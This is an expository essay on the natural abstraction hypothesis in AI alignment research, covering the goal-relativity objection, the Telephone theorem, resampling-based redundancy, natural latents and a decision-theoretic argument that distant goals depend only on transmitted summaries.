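# The reply that far-reaching goals depend only on redundantly transmitted information

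## The objection that summaries depend on goals, and the reply in outline

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the structure of the physical world leads many different kinds of mind to form roughly the same concepts. People, animals and machine-learning systems that all have to deal with trees, for example, would develop roughly the same concept of a tree. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend), has worked on the idea since around 2020, mostly in posts on research forums. His interest is partly practical, because people care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly ever about quantum states, and it would be much easier to specify what they want to an AI system that had the same concepts.

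An obvious objection is that good concepts depend on goals, and different minds may have very different goals. Wentworth's main reply is that goals affect which concepts are good less than it seems, because a goal about something far away can depend on a nearby system only through the little information about that system that reaches that far.

### Summaries of a system

A full description of a box of gas lists the position and velocity of every molecule. That takes six numbers per molecule, or something like 10²⁴ numbers for a modest box. An engineer who wants to know how hard the gas will push on a piston ignores nearly all of this and works with pressure, volume and temperature. If X is the detailed state, a summary is any function f(X) that keeps some of the information in X and discards the rest. Pressure, volume and temperature together form a summary. A summary doesn't have to be useful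 under this definition, so the number of molecules in the left half of the box also counts, as does the position of one arbitrary molecule.

Solid objects compress just as drastically. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth said that about six numbers fix the position of a water bottle, although it contains something like a mole of particles. (The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that one also needs to know whether the lid is open.) A summary can also omit a feature entirely instead of describing it coarsely. Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, observes that the textbook model of a mass on a frictionless plane leaves out the friction that a real plane has. The model is still good as long as friction makes little difference to the questions at hand.

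*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides the hypothesis into three parts. First, for most systems, the information that matters far away is much lower-dimensional than the system itself, meaning that far fewer numbers are needed to state it. Second, these small summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Third, a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn approximately the same summaries. Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly empirical, though he hopes to prove theorems about the third part. The hypothesis could have been false, and he contrasts our world with an imaginary universe that works like a cryptographic hash function, where most bits depend on most other bits and nobody can predict anything without knowing nearly everything.

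### The objection

A summary discards information, and which information can safely be discarded depends on what one wants to know or bring about. So a summary can only be good relative to a goal or question.

Millidge turns this into mathematics. He starts with a set of questions about the system, which he calls queries. To test a summary, he fills in the discarded detail with the most noncommittal guess compatible with it (the probability distribution of maximum entropy), puts each query to this stand-in and to the real system, and measures how far the two answers differ. The overall loss is the average over queries, weighted by the probability of each:

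L = Σ p(Qᵢ) · L(Qᵢ)

Goals enter through the choice of queries and the weights p(Qᵢ). Somebody who wants to know how fast the mass will slide puts all the weight on questions about motion and can ignore its temperature, but somebody who has to pick it up afterwards may need to know how hot it is. Only rather special systems have a summary with zero loss on every possible query. For other systems, one has to choose among imperfect summaries, and their ranking can change with the weights. In Millidge's words, "The goodness of any abstraction is relative to the queries one makes of it." He does not conclude that natural abstractions are a mistake. He suspects, on what he admits are intuitive grounds, that many systems have summaries that serve many queries at once, though his definition does not guarantee this.

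*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), a forum post, describes a toy case in which two systems play a game on a 6 by 6 grid of black and white pixels. Each system can move a cursor and flip the pixel under it. They see the same grid, have the same hardware and face the same pressure to keep their programs short. They differ only in their utility functions, which assign a number to every outcome, higher for better. Each system tries to make its expected number as large as possible. System A gets a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. System B gets a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the inner 4 by 4 square. A short program for A will group pixels into top and bottom, while a short program for B will group them into rim and middle.

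This is a thought experiment, and the post offers no trained systems, but the conclusion is hard to dispute. Each half of the grid has 10 rim pixels and 8 inner ones, so learning that a pixel lies in the top half doesn't change the odds that it lies on the rim. The mutual information between the two sortings is therefore zero. Mutual information is the average number of bits you learn about one variable by learning another. A die roll and its parity (even or odd) share exactly one bit, and the rolls of two separate dice share none.

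Human examples are harder to interpret. A commenter on Wentworth's project post brought up traditional Polynesian navigators, who steer between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took the third island for an emergency refuge, but it can't always be one because sometimes it doesn't exist. People who navigate with bird's-eye charts cross the same sea with the same aim, yet they and the traditional navigators have great trouble following each other's concepts. This is stronger evidence that concepts vary with tools and training than that they vary with goals.

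Wentworth ran into the same difficulty. *Public Static: What is Abstraction?*, his write-up of the formal definitions, begins much as Millidge does, with a low-level model, a set of queries, and a high-level model that keeps exactly the information relevant to those queries. But under this definition, any map of any territory counts as an abstraction if the queries are chosen to match the information in the map. To make the definition useful, he needed a way to choose the queries that didn't depend on anyone's goals, so he used distance.

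### The reply

"Far away" here refers more to causal distance than to physical distance. A causal graph is a diagram with a dot for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each variable it directly affects. For example, pressing a key on a computer changes voltages in the chip, the voltages change the picture on the screen, and the picture changes what the user writes on a notepad, which gives four dots in a row. A Markov blanket around part of a graph is a set of variables through which all influence between that part and the rest has to pass. In this chain, the screen is a blanket between the chip and the notepad. Wentworth told AXRP that he thinks of distance as a sequence of nested blankets, like shells in space and time, with far-away things outside many shells. Filan noted that the shells could be tightly or loosely packed, so "three units away" has no meaning, and Wentworth agreed.

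Every shell contains variables that nobody is tracking, and their jostling acts as noise on whatever passes through. Fine detail about X gets lost on the way, and some summary f(X) gets through. For any variable Y that is not too close to X, Wentworth's condition is

P[Y | X] = P[Y | f(X)]

In words, someone who knows every detail of X can predict Y no better than someone who knows only the summary f(X). Statisticians say that X and Y are conditionally independent given f(X), or that f(X) screens off X from Y. For example, if two commuters decide whether to carry umbrellas based only on the same weather forecast, one commuter's choice helps predict the other's. It doesn't help someone who has already read the forecast, because the forecast screens off each choice from the other. One reader asked Wentworth whether a brick wall is really "noisy" or just opaque, and added that the equation holds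 either way, which seems right.

Wentworth illustrates the condition with a computer chip and a star. When someone types "4+3" into a computer, the arithmetic runs on continuously varying voltages in tiny patches of metal and silicon. Anything more than a few microns from a transistor responds only to whether the transistor is on or off, so the exact voltage doesn't affect what appears on the screen. Similarly, the interior of a distant star is roiling plasma, but an astronomer predicting the path of the sun can treat the star as a point, because at that range its pull depends almost entirely on its total mass, momentum and position.

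A statistician would call f(X) a sufficient statistic, a function of the data that keeps all the information the data contain about some target. For a person estimating the bias of a coin from a hundred flips, the number of heads is sufficient, and the order of the flips adds nothing. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a survey and critique of Wentworth's programme, states his results in these terms, including the Telephone theorem, according to which information passed along an endless chain of steps is either conserved or lost. But a statistic is only sufficient for a particular target, and someone who wants to know whether the first flip came up heads does need the order. So the objection still applies when the results are put in statistical terms, and the reply depends on the words "for any Y which is not too close", which require one small f(X) to be sufficient for all the distant targets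 together.

Suppose an agent's utility function depends only on far-away things. Any two detailed states of X with the same f(X) then give the same probabilities for everything the agent cares about. They therefore have the same expected utility, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. Wentworth first gave this reply in a post about what sort of agents to expect in a universe that abstracts well, arguing that if an agent's goals do not explicitly involve things close to X, the agent cares only about controlling f(X). For example, a person running a payroll program wants certain transistors on and others off but does not care about the exact voltage. The details of X can still matter as a means, but only through their effect on f(X). Wentworth also inferred that agents with quite different goals will compete over the same high-level quantities.

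Wentworth put the point differently in 2021, in the comments on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*. A reader had suggested a link with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different final goals tend to want the same means, such as money or energy. The reader thought that most utility functions might depend on the same aspects of most systems. Wentworth agreed, and answered that natural abstractions are exactly the information "relevant to many different things in many different places", and so the information likely to matter to whatever a particular agent cares about. He also imagined the earth destroyed except for one tree. Much of that tree's DNA sequence would then predict nothing far away and would not be a natural abstraction, whereas in a world full of genetically similar trees the typical sequence could well be one.

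I doubt that these are quite the same argument.

The 2021 version replaces the original's strict "if" with a claim about likelihood, so it also covers agents whose goals nobody has specified. It allows exceptions, because an agent might happen to care about one of the few places where a detail that has no effect elsewhere makes a difference.

### Three claims inside the reply

The reply conflates three claims, about influence, wanting and use, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

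The claim about influence concerns what in X can make a usable difference to a distant Y. It does not refer to agents, so it would be true or false even in a universe without them. Wentworth has theorems about this claim for worlds in which things interact directly only with their neighbours. As *Natural Abstractions* points out, the theorems do not show that the surviving summary is small. The support for that part of the claim comes from cases like the transistor and the star.

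What an agent with a distant goal can have reason to want about X is a question of decision theory. The answer follows, in the few lines given above, from the claim about influence and the premise about the utility function. Anyone who wants to resist it has to attack the premise. The pixel game does not satisfy the premise, because each pixel counts directly towards the score, with no noisy intermediates between the board and the goal. Systems A and B are therefore not a counterexample to this step, though they show that the argument does not cover some goals. Wentworth also thinks, less obviously, that a goal about the later position of a single gas molecule gives no reason to abandon pressure, volume and temperature.

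The other two claims do not establish which summaries agents will use. An agent with no reason to control anything beyond f(X) may still track only part of it. Wentworth grants this, writing in the 2021 comments that an alien who observes the earth but cares about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of trees. He holds that values help to select concepts from a roughly discrete set of available ones but do not affect what the set contains. When Filan asked him in 2022 which agents were supposed to converge, he answered that the mathematics did not yet explicitly address this. The 2023 survey found no theorem showing that evolution or training produces minds with these summaries.

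In his reply to *Abstractions are not Natural*, he nonetheless said that systems don't need similar utility functions to converge, and that a failure to converge across different ones is among the most canonical things that would falsify the hypothesis. He added the condition that the goals and environment must reward fairly general-purpose capabilities, and the system must actually acquire them. A capable agent with a strange, fine-grained goal could in principle model the world some other way, but he expects natural abstractions to be instrumentally "cheaper". That claim is about how much effort thinking takes, which the screening-off equation has no term for. *Natural Abstraction: Convergent Preferences Over Information Structures* examines when different utility functions would favour keeping the same information, in a simplified version of the problem where an agent can pass only some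 of its information through a bottleneck.

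## How information is lost and kept over distance

Theorems support the claim about influence. In them, the distance from X to Y is the number of nested Markov blankets, or layers, between the two. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) compares the states of successive blankets to the messages in the party game Telephone, where each player whispers to the next what they think they heard.

The layers can lie in space. When someone estimates a toaster's temperature from the air across the kitchen, the layers are the shells of air in between, which pass the heat along. Layers can also lie in time. For an undisturbed box of gas, they are snapshots of all the molecules at successive moments, and the last snapshot is far from the first even though the gas stays in place. Similarly, a rumour can go through ten retellings between two people at adjacent desks. Since physical influences only pass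 between neighbours, anything distant in space or time has many layers in between.

### The Telephone theorem

Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on the versions that follow. Each version depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, so the sequence is a Markov chain. The mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) measures how much information about the original remains in the nth version.

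This quantity can never rise. Player 12 has only player 11's version to work with, and no amount of thought will restore information about the original that player 11's version no longer contains. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality:

I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀; Mₙ)

Mutual information with the original never rises and can't be negative, so if it starts out finite, it must approach a limit. That limit may be zero, in which case nothing about the original survives. Near the limit, the remaining drops must be tiny, because their total can't exceed the small gap that is left. So any information that survives indefinitely must pass almost undamaged through all the later steps.

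The theorem also describes what carries the surviving information. Suppose Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ contain exactly the same information about M₀. Let fₙ(Mₙ) be the probabilities that an ideal listener would give to the possible originals after hearing Mₙ, and define fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) in the same way. A listener who heard both versions would learn nothing from Mₙ₊₁ that Mₙ hadn't told them, because Mₙ₊₁ comes from Mₙ. They would also learn nothing from Mₙ that Mₙ₊₁ hadn't told them, because no information went missing in between. Their final probabilities therefore equal both fₙ(Mₙ) and fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁), so that

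fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1

Wentworth calls such an equality a deterministic constraint. In the party game, the words usually change beyond recognition, but players can often still guess the original message's length, since each whispers about as much as they heard. In the undisturbed box of gas, the energy, the volume and the number of molecules stay the same from one snapshot to the next, and he expects all other information about the molecules to be lost eventually. The message may change form along the way. Air near a toaster is systematically cooler than the toaster, but someone who knows by how much can still work out the toaster's temperature from the air's. Only unpredictable disturbances, such as draughts, destroy information.

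*Natural Abstractions* came with a full proof of the theorem, but how much the theorem establishes is less clear. One commenter under Wentworth's post called the mathematics "pretty tautological", because fₙ is just the best available prediction of M₀ and the theorem is that uncertainty about M₀ eventually stops growing. The 2023 survey *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* adds in an appendix that the theorem also holds for a chain that passes on every detail perfectly, so it can't show that the surviving summary is small. In the gas example, the short list of conserved quantities comes from physics rather than the theorem.

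The commenter also noticed that the theorem answers the reverse of the question Wentworth needs answered. It describes which features of a distant layer carry information about a fixed starting point, but the reply to the goal-relativity objection depends on which features of X affect distant things. A short argument partly closes this gap. If two states of X give the same probabilities for everything in layer n, they also give the same probabilities for everything in layer n + 1, because X affects layer n + 1 only through layer n. As distance grows, distinctions among states of X can therefore stop making a difference, but none can start to. But this argument covers only one sequence of layers at a time, and a different sequence, leading to different distant things, might preserve different features of X.

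### A noisy bit and a family of strings

Suppose that a row of people pass on a single yes or no, and each of them gets it wrong 1% of the time. Each step multiplies the correlation with the original by 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so after n steps the correlation is 0.98ⁿ. If yes and no were equally likely at the start, the information runs down like this:

| Steps | Correlation with the original | Chance that the copy is right | Information about the original |
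|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 99% | 0.92 bits |
| 10 | 0.82 | 91% | 0.56 bits |
| 100 | 0.13 | 57% | 0.013 bits |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 50% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits |

In the long run, each step removes about 4% of the remaining information, so none is left in the limit. Information can survive only if errors become rarer along the way. If the chance of an error started at 1% and halved at every step, the correlation would settle at about 0.96.

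The correlation in the table doesn't reach zero at any finite distance. A yes at the start still makes a yes at the end slightly more likely, so a summary of X that leaves out the bit satisfies P[Y | X] = P[Y | f(X)] only approximately. Whether the remaining 0.013 bits could matter to someone depends on what they have at stake.

Wentworth himself uses an example with string to show what he calls "the big loophole" in the slogan that information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original, with an independent random error in each, and throws the original away. They then cut two new pieces to match each of those, throw the old ones away, and keep repeating the process. No string is an exact copy of another, but a good deal of information about the original length survives forever.

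The average length of each layer carries that information. Let s² be the variance of the error in a single cut (its average squared size). Layer n has 2ⁿ strings, and averaging over them divides the variance of their fresh errors by 2ⁿ. The average of layer n therefore differs from the original length by an error with variance

s²/2 + s²/4 + … + s²/2ⁿ = s²(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)

However long the process runs, this variance never exceeds s², the variance of one cut. In a single line of copies, with one new string cut from each old one, the variance would grow to n·s² after n steps. Suppose that original lengths vary by about 10 cm and cuts are off by about 1 cm, both following a bell curve. After a hundred steps, the single line retains half a bit about the original length, and the average over all the doubled strings retains about 3.3 bits.

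This protection takes about 10³⁰ strings for a hundred doublings, and it helps only people who can measure many of them. Anybody who picks up a single string from layer 100 does no better than the last person in the single line, because that string has also been through a hundred cuts. Wentworth suspects that every quantity conserved only in the limit is likewise an average over many independent errors, but he says he doesn't know. According to the appendix, the probability that neighbouring layers agree exactly in a case like this one is zero at every step, although the difference between them shrinks towards zero.

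Copies protect a yes-or-no message even better if something corrects errors along the way. If each person in the row hears the message three times, with an independent 1% chance of error each time, and passes on the majority version without error, the chance of a mistake per step falls from 1% to 0.03%. After a hundred steps, 0.81 bits remain instead of 0.013. Digital circuits also correct errors, because each gate pushes a slightly wrong voltage back towards fully on or fully off. This is much of the reason why information about a transistor's on/off state travels so much better than information about its exact voltage.

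### Chaos

A 1% error is an arbitrary choice, and errors matter far more in much of the physical world. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. When one billiard ball strikes another slightly off the expected spot, it leaves at a slightly different angle, which becomes a larger error in position by the next collision. Each collision multiplies the error by roughly the distance travelled divided by the ball's radius, which can be as much as 30 on a billiard table. At that rate, seven collisions multiply the original error by 30⁷, or about 22 billion.

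A reader of Wentworth's posts used this figure to argue that the gravity of a player standing on one side of the table rather than the other makes the balls unpredictable after seven collisions. Wentworth doubted this at first because he had assumed that each collision only doubles the error, which would multiply it by just 128 after seven. A rough check supports the reader's estimate. A 60 kg person a metre away accelerates a ball by about 4 × 10⁻⁹ metres per second squared, which shifts it by two billionths of a metre in the first second. Multiplied by 22 billion, that is more than 40 metres. Even if each collision magnified the error by only 10, seven would turn it into 2 centimetres, most of the radius of a ball. The reader also estimated that shifting one electron at the edge of the observable universe by a Planck length (about 10⁻³⁵ metres) would spoil predictions about gas molecules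 after 30 or 40 collisions.

Chaos does not destroy information by itself. In classical physics, the final positions and velocities of all the balls determine the initial ones, so someone who had measured everything exactly could calculate how the balls started. But chaos makes the later path of each ball depend on all the other balls, and on the player too. As Wentworth pointed out, not knowing about any one of them ruins the prediction, and in a large system there is always something that nobody has measured. The initial detail still influences where the balls end up, sometimes enormously, but nobody can infer it from the outcome or use it to control the outcome.

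Mutual information can miss losses caused by limits on computation. *Natural Abstractions* gives the example of a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The output contains all the information about the input, so mutual information, the measure used in the Telephone theorem, shows no loss, even though nobody can recover any of that information in practice. Agents with limited computing power therefore lose more information over distance than the theorem implies, which on the whole supports the reply. Two such agents could also have the same information and still be unable to translate each other's concepts.

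### One letter and many copies

The strings and the majority vote rely on many copies existing at once, but information can also travel a long way in a single copy. A sealed letter can pass through a hundred couriers, but if the bag carrying it burns along the way, what it says is lost. A newspaper story survives the burning of one copy because thousands of others exist.

The survey nonetheless counts faithfully transmitted information as redundant because every layer contains it. Someone could open the letter at the twelfth courier or the eightieth and learn the same thing. The contents are therefore redundant across stages, even though they are in only one place at each stage. The Telephone theorem needs only redundancy across stages. Copies in many places matter because they make faithful transmission possible when each channel is noisy and allow people in different places to learn the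 same thing.

### Redundancy by resampling

The reply needs one summary of X that works for all distant targets together, but the Telephone theorem provides a separate one for each sequence of layers. Wentworth (2022), in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, tried to fix this by defining redundancy without reference to a particular sequence. The definition uses a set of variables with starting values and a joint probability distribution. A procedure picks one variable at random and replaces its value with a new one drawn from the distribution, given the current values of all the others. Whatever information about the starting values remains after many repetitions counts as redundant.

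For example, one can take a large collection of human genomes, erase one person's genome, and randomly draw a new one based on the others. Wherever the others all agree, the new sequence will match the old one. If 10% of them have a certain mutation, the new genome has about a 10% chance of getting it, whether or not the old one had it. The process preserves only what human genomes have in common.

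Wentworth's main physical example is a gear in a gearbox, divided into patches of metal a few nanometres across, with perhaps a hundred atoms each. If the state of one patch is erased and resampled, the patch still turns at the same speed, because the other patches determine how fast the gear is turning, but the motions of its individual atoms change. Wentworth's central claim was that far-apart parts of a system are independent given everything that survives resampling, whichever sequence of layers is used to define "far apart". For the gear, the rotation speed would then be the whole summary if nothing else survives.

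Statisticians already use this procedure, called Gibbs sampling, and value it because its results eventually stop depending on the starting point, which makes it an awkward basis for defining what information lasts. Wentworth's smallest example is a coin flip with a written record. If the record is always right, each restores the other and the result survives forever, but if it is wrong 10% of the time, a hundred rounds of resampling erase practically everything. He also considers a stick with n separate measurements of its length, each with a typical error of σ. Every round shifts the length by about σ/√n, and the shifts accumulate like a random walk, so the original value fades after roughly n rounds. With a million measurements and a hundred rounds, the drift is only a hundredth or two of σ. Whether the length counts as redundant therefore depends on whether the number of variables grows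 faster than the number of rounds. Wentworth left the question of limits open, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later".

The proofs have worse problems. The argument that distant parts are independent relies on an earlier theorem, which says that interactions stay local once one knows the redundant information. Wentworth told the 2023 survey team that his proof of this theorem was wrong and that the theorem itself might be. A separate argument supports the weaker claim that everything the Telephone theorem lets through should be part of the redundant information. If a quantity can be worked out from every layer, then resampling a variable in one layer leaves it intact, because the other layers still fix it. The survey repeats this argument but describes it as a sketch that nobody has formalised. It is therefore still a conjecture that a single summary serves all distant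 targets, and that this summary is small. Wentworth wrote in 2022 that the existence of low-dimensional summaries was "basically proven", but he later agreed that this was too strong and that he had been relying on an intuition from physics that conserved quantities are few.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and David Lorell's more recent *Natural Latents* (2025) dispenses with the infinite chain. It considers two or more observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂ in the simplest case, and a latent variable Λ, a quantity that appears in someone's model without being directly observed. Λ must meet two conditions. Mediation requires that X₁ and X₂ be independent given Λ, so that Λ accounts for all the dependence between them. The bias of a die, for example, mediates between its rolls. Redundancy requires that Λ can be worked out from each part alone. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant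 because almost any small patch of the bicycle's frame shows it.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of the gas. Both chunks have the same temperature, and someone who knows it can learn nothing more about the molecules in one chunk from the molecules in the other.

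Their first theorem says that any mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and some other quantity R can be worked out from either of them. Given Λ, the two parts are independent, so the value of R worked out from X₁ and the value worked out from X₂ are independent as well. Yet they always agree. Two independent quantities can only always agree if neither of them varies, so Λ must fix R. The result also holds approximately. Writing H(A | B) for the uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains for someone who knows B, one can show that

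H(R | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)

The first term on the right measures how far Λ falls short of mediating, and the other two measure how far R falls short of being redundant. In the paper's example, Carol flips a biased coin a thousand times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another thousand times. She initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch leaves only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about it on average. By the inequality, knowing the bias must also leave at most about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the majority result, and it actually leaves about 0.04.

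Wentworth and Lorell use this to derive a result about translation between minds. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but their models may contain entirely different latents, as long as each latent mediates between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses. No other kind of latent guarantees this, because Bob's latent might be X₁ itself, or X₂, so each of these alone must determine Alice's.

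This argument uses no queries, weights or utility functions, so it is the most direct support in Wentworth's work for concepts that don't depend on goals. But the premise about Bob is strong. His model has to explain the entire connection between X₁ and X₂, and somebody who only cares about a small part of what goes on in them may not need such a model. Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one requires the parts to share some quantity, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and to be independent given its value, which is the same deterministic constraint as in the Telephone theorem. For example, the bias of a die mediates between two single rolls, but nobody can determine it from one roll. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes a weaker form of redundancy that allows such cases, in which all the parts but one must give roughly the same information as all of them, as 999 rolls do compared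 with 1,000. The error bounds under this weaker condition are much looser.

One of the supporting results turned out to be wrong. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which Wentworth and Lorell posted in late summer 2025, concerned latents that are redundant in a looser sense, where once either X₁ or X₂ is known, the other adds at most ε of information about Λ. If one erases Λ and redraws it from X₂ alone, the new version depends on X₁ only through X₂, so one of the two conditions holds exactly. Wentworth and Lorell claimed that the other condition still held to within 9ε. In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed them a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold.

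*Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) replaced the result at the end of that month by changing the measure of error. The original version used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the mismatch between two probability distributions over only one of them. A commenter suggested that this caused the problem, since the measure can give little weight to large mistakes about outcomes that are rare before the redrawing and common after it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it penalises mistakes in both directions. With this measure, each error after redrawing is at most five times the sum of the original errors, and the bound now covers mediation as well as redundancy. Lorell says he isn't sure which measure of error is right for this work. The theorem about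 mediators and redundant quantities doesn't depend on the withdrawn result, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves it independently.

### Finite distances

The Telephone theorem concerns infinitely many layers, and *Natural Abstractions* objects that useful concepts apply over much shorter distances. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but in another galaxy it is a low-level detail that noise has erased, and by the heat death of the universe no trace of it will remain. So if "far away" meant infinitely far, gears would have no natural summary, and presumably trees wouldn't either. Wentworth agreed and said finite versions of the theory had been a major focus of his recent work.

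The simple argument behind the theorem also gives a result at finite distances. If M₀ contains 1,000 bits, fewer than 1,000 steps can lose more than one bit each, so nearly all the steps in a million-layer chain are nearly lossless. This result is weak because a slow, steady leak like that of the noisy bit also satisfies it, whereas a concept like "rotation speed" seems to require a long stretch over which almost nothing changes.

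The survey's appendix suggests looking for such stretches by choosing a target Y and removing a system's variables one at a time, always taking the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. With n variables, the total loss can't exceed the uncertainty H(Y), so at some point a removal must lose no more than H(Y)/n. The remaining variables are then redundant about Y, since removing any one of them loses little information about it. The appendix conjectures that interesting abstractions are found at these plateaus. A gear would fit the idea if information about it fell steeply over the first few microns, as details of individual atoms' motion were lost, then stayed level across the room and fell again much further out. That is plausible for gears, but whether most systems have distinct levels like this or lose detail gradually is an open question.

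### The choice of variables

The other main objection in the survey is that redundancy depends on how one divides a system into variables. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero. Either particle's position determines the side, so the side is redundant information. But the pair can be described equally well by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles, and physicists regularly use both descriptions. In the second, the centre of mass determines the side and the separation doesn't, so the information is no longer redundant, although the particles haven't changed.

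Wentworth replied that the local structure of our universe strongly favours one way of dividing it up. He argued that it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five widely separated patches of space and time, and that the result doesn't depend on how one describes the inside of each patch. One critic remained sceptical, because it seems reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, and this description mixes all of them together. The critic added that a long series of small, overlapping changes of description can add up to one that involves the whole system.

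The objection does more damage to redundancy than to the Telephone theorem. Redescribing a layer without discarding anything leaves its mutual information with other layers unchanged. If both particles belong to the same layer, positions and centre-of-mass coordinates pass on the same information to the next one, so the argument about distance works in either description. The argument fails for a description that mixes layers, such as one with a variable that combines the state of the toaster with the reading on a thermometer across the room. *Natural Latents* assumes that Alice and Bob agree on some way of dividing what they observe into X₁ and X₂, so its theorem guarantees nothing about a mind that divides the world in an entirely different way.

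## Why goals about distant things depend only on what is transmitted

Suppose a system X affects a distant Y only through some summary f(X). A chain of hilltop beacons is a simple example. When invaders land, the keeper on the coast lights a fire, the keeper on the next hill sees it and lights another, and so on until the last fire warns a town far inland to shut its gates. X is the full physical state of the first beacon, down to the position of every log, and Y is whether the gates are shut in time. The second keeper can see only whether the first beacon is burning, so f(X) has two values, lit and unlit.

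The townspeople want the gates shut and the invaders want them open. Both therefore care whether the first beacon is burning, but neither has any reason to care whether it burns oak or pine. (If pine were easier to light, the wood would matter through its effect on f(X).)

### The proof

The argument has three premises. The summary f(X) screens off X from Y, the agent's utility u depends only on Y, and the agent ranks its options by expected utility, which is the average of u weighted by the probability of each outcome. For any detailed state x,

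E[u(Y) | X = x] = Σ u(y) · P[y | X = x]

= Σ u(y) · P[y | f(X) = f(x)]

= E[u(Y) | f(X) = f(x)]

The second line uses the screening-off condition, and the other two apply the definition of expected value. Suppose a lit beacon gives a 90% chance of shut gates and an unlit one gives 5%. For someone who values shut gates at 100 and open gates at 0, every lit state has an expected utility of 90 and every unlit state has 5. Different values for shut and open gates would change these two numbers, but lit oak and lit pine would still have the same expected utility.

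The proof puts no restriction on u, and it doesn't really need expected utility either. Two states with the same f(X) give the same probability to every outcome, so an agent who looked only at the worst possible outcome would also be indifferent between them. The premise that utility depends only on Y matters much more. That premise is false for a keeper who thinks burning oak is sacrilege, and for a citizen who cares how the gates came to be shut.

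The same reasoning applies to agents who can observe X but can't change it. A merchant in another city might be deciding whether to send goods to the town. For each decision a, the expected value of u(Y, a) is the same given X as given f(X), so once he knows the beacon is lit, a report on the type of wood doesn't help him decide. This assumes that his decision doesn't change the connection between the beacon and the gates.

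### The coarsest summary that serves every goal

The converse also holds. If two states of X give different probabilities to some outcome y, then a goal that assigns 1 to y and 0 to everything else distinguishes between them. A summary that serves every possible goal about Y must therefore keep two states apart whenever they give different probabilities for Y, and the proof above allows it to merge them whenever they don't. The coarsest such summary sorts the states of X by the probabilities they give to Y:

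f*(x) = P[Y | X = x]

Any single goal may need less than this.

Telling two states apart matters to an observer only if it changes a decision, and there is always some decision that it changes. Suppose y has a 90% chance in one state and a 60% chance in the other, and a ticket that costs 75p pays £1 if y happens. The ticket is worth buying in the first state but not in the second, so anybody who can't tell the states apart will sometimes choose wrongly. *Natural Abstraction*, the forum post about when different utility functions favour the same information, proves this in general. If two observations give different probabilities for the system an agent cares about, one can construct two actions such that the first is better after one observation and the second is better after the other. An agent with fewer internal messages than f* has values must use the same message for two such observations,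 so it will do worse for some goal.

These results are closely related to a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell developed in papers from 1951 and 1953. Here, an experiment is anything that produces a signal depending on the unknown state of the world, such as a medical test. According to Blackwell's theorem, one experiment is at least as good as another for every possible goal exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. This means that someone with the first signal could produce the second by adding noise or discarding detail, without looking at the world again.

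One direction of the proof is easy, because anyone with the better signal can garble it and then do whatever they would have done with the worse one. For the other direction, suppose that no garbling of signal A reproduces signal B. Then B allows some pattern of behaviour (a probability for each action in each state of the world) that A does not. The patterns that A allows form a convex set, one without dents or holes, and B's extra pattern is a point outside it, so a flat surface can separate the two. The direction perpendicular to this surface gives a number for each combination of state and action. These numbers define a utility function, and an agent with that utility function does better with B than with A.

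Most pairs of signals can't be ranked this way. Learning whether a die roll was even provides one bit of information, and learning whether it was a six provides only 0.65 bits, but someone betting on sixes would rather know whether it was a six. Blackwell's theorem is therefore stronger than the data processing inequality for the game of Telephone. Player 12's version of the message is a garbling of player 11's, so player 11's is at least as useful for every goal about the original, which having more bits would not guarantee by itself.

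*Natural Abstraction* also extends the theorem to agents who observe X but care only about some other system. One signal is at least as good as another for every goal about that system if it is at least as good a signal about the system, regardless of what either reveals about X. For example, a lookout's report of "lit, oak" reveals more about the beacon than a report of "lit", but if f(X) screens off X exactly, the two reports are equally useful for every goal about the gates.

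### Faint traces

The exact version of the argument is too weak to be much use, because with ordinary noise f* may discard nothing. If pine burns slightly brighter than oak, the second keeper is slightly more likely to notice it through the mist. Lit pine and lit oak then give different probabilities for shut gates, so f* has to distinguish them. The same applies to the arrangement of the logs. Two states of X share a value of f* only if they give exactly the same probabilities for Y, which would be a coincidence where noise weakens an effect without eliminating it. If no two states give the same probabilities, the smallest summary that serves every goal about Y contains as much information as X itself.

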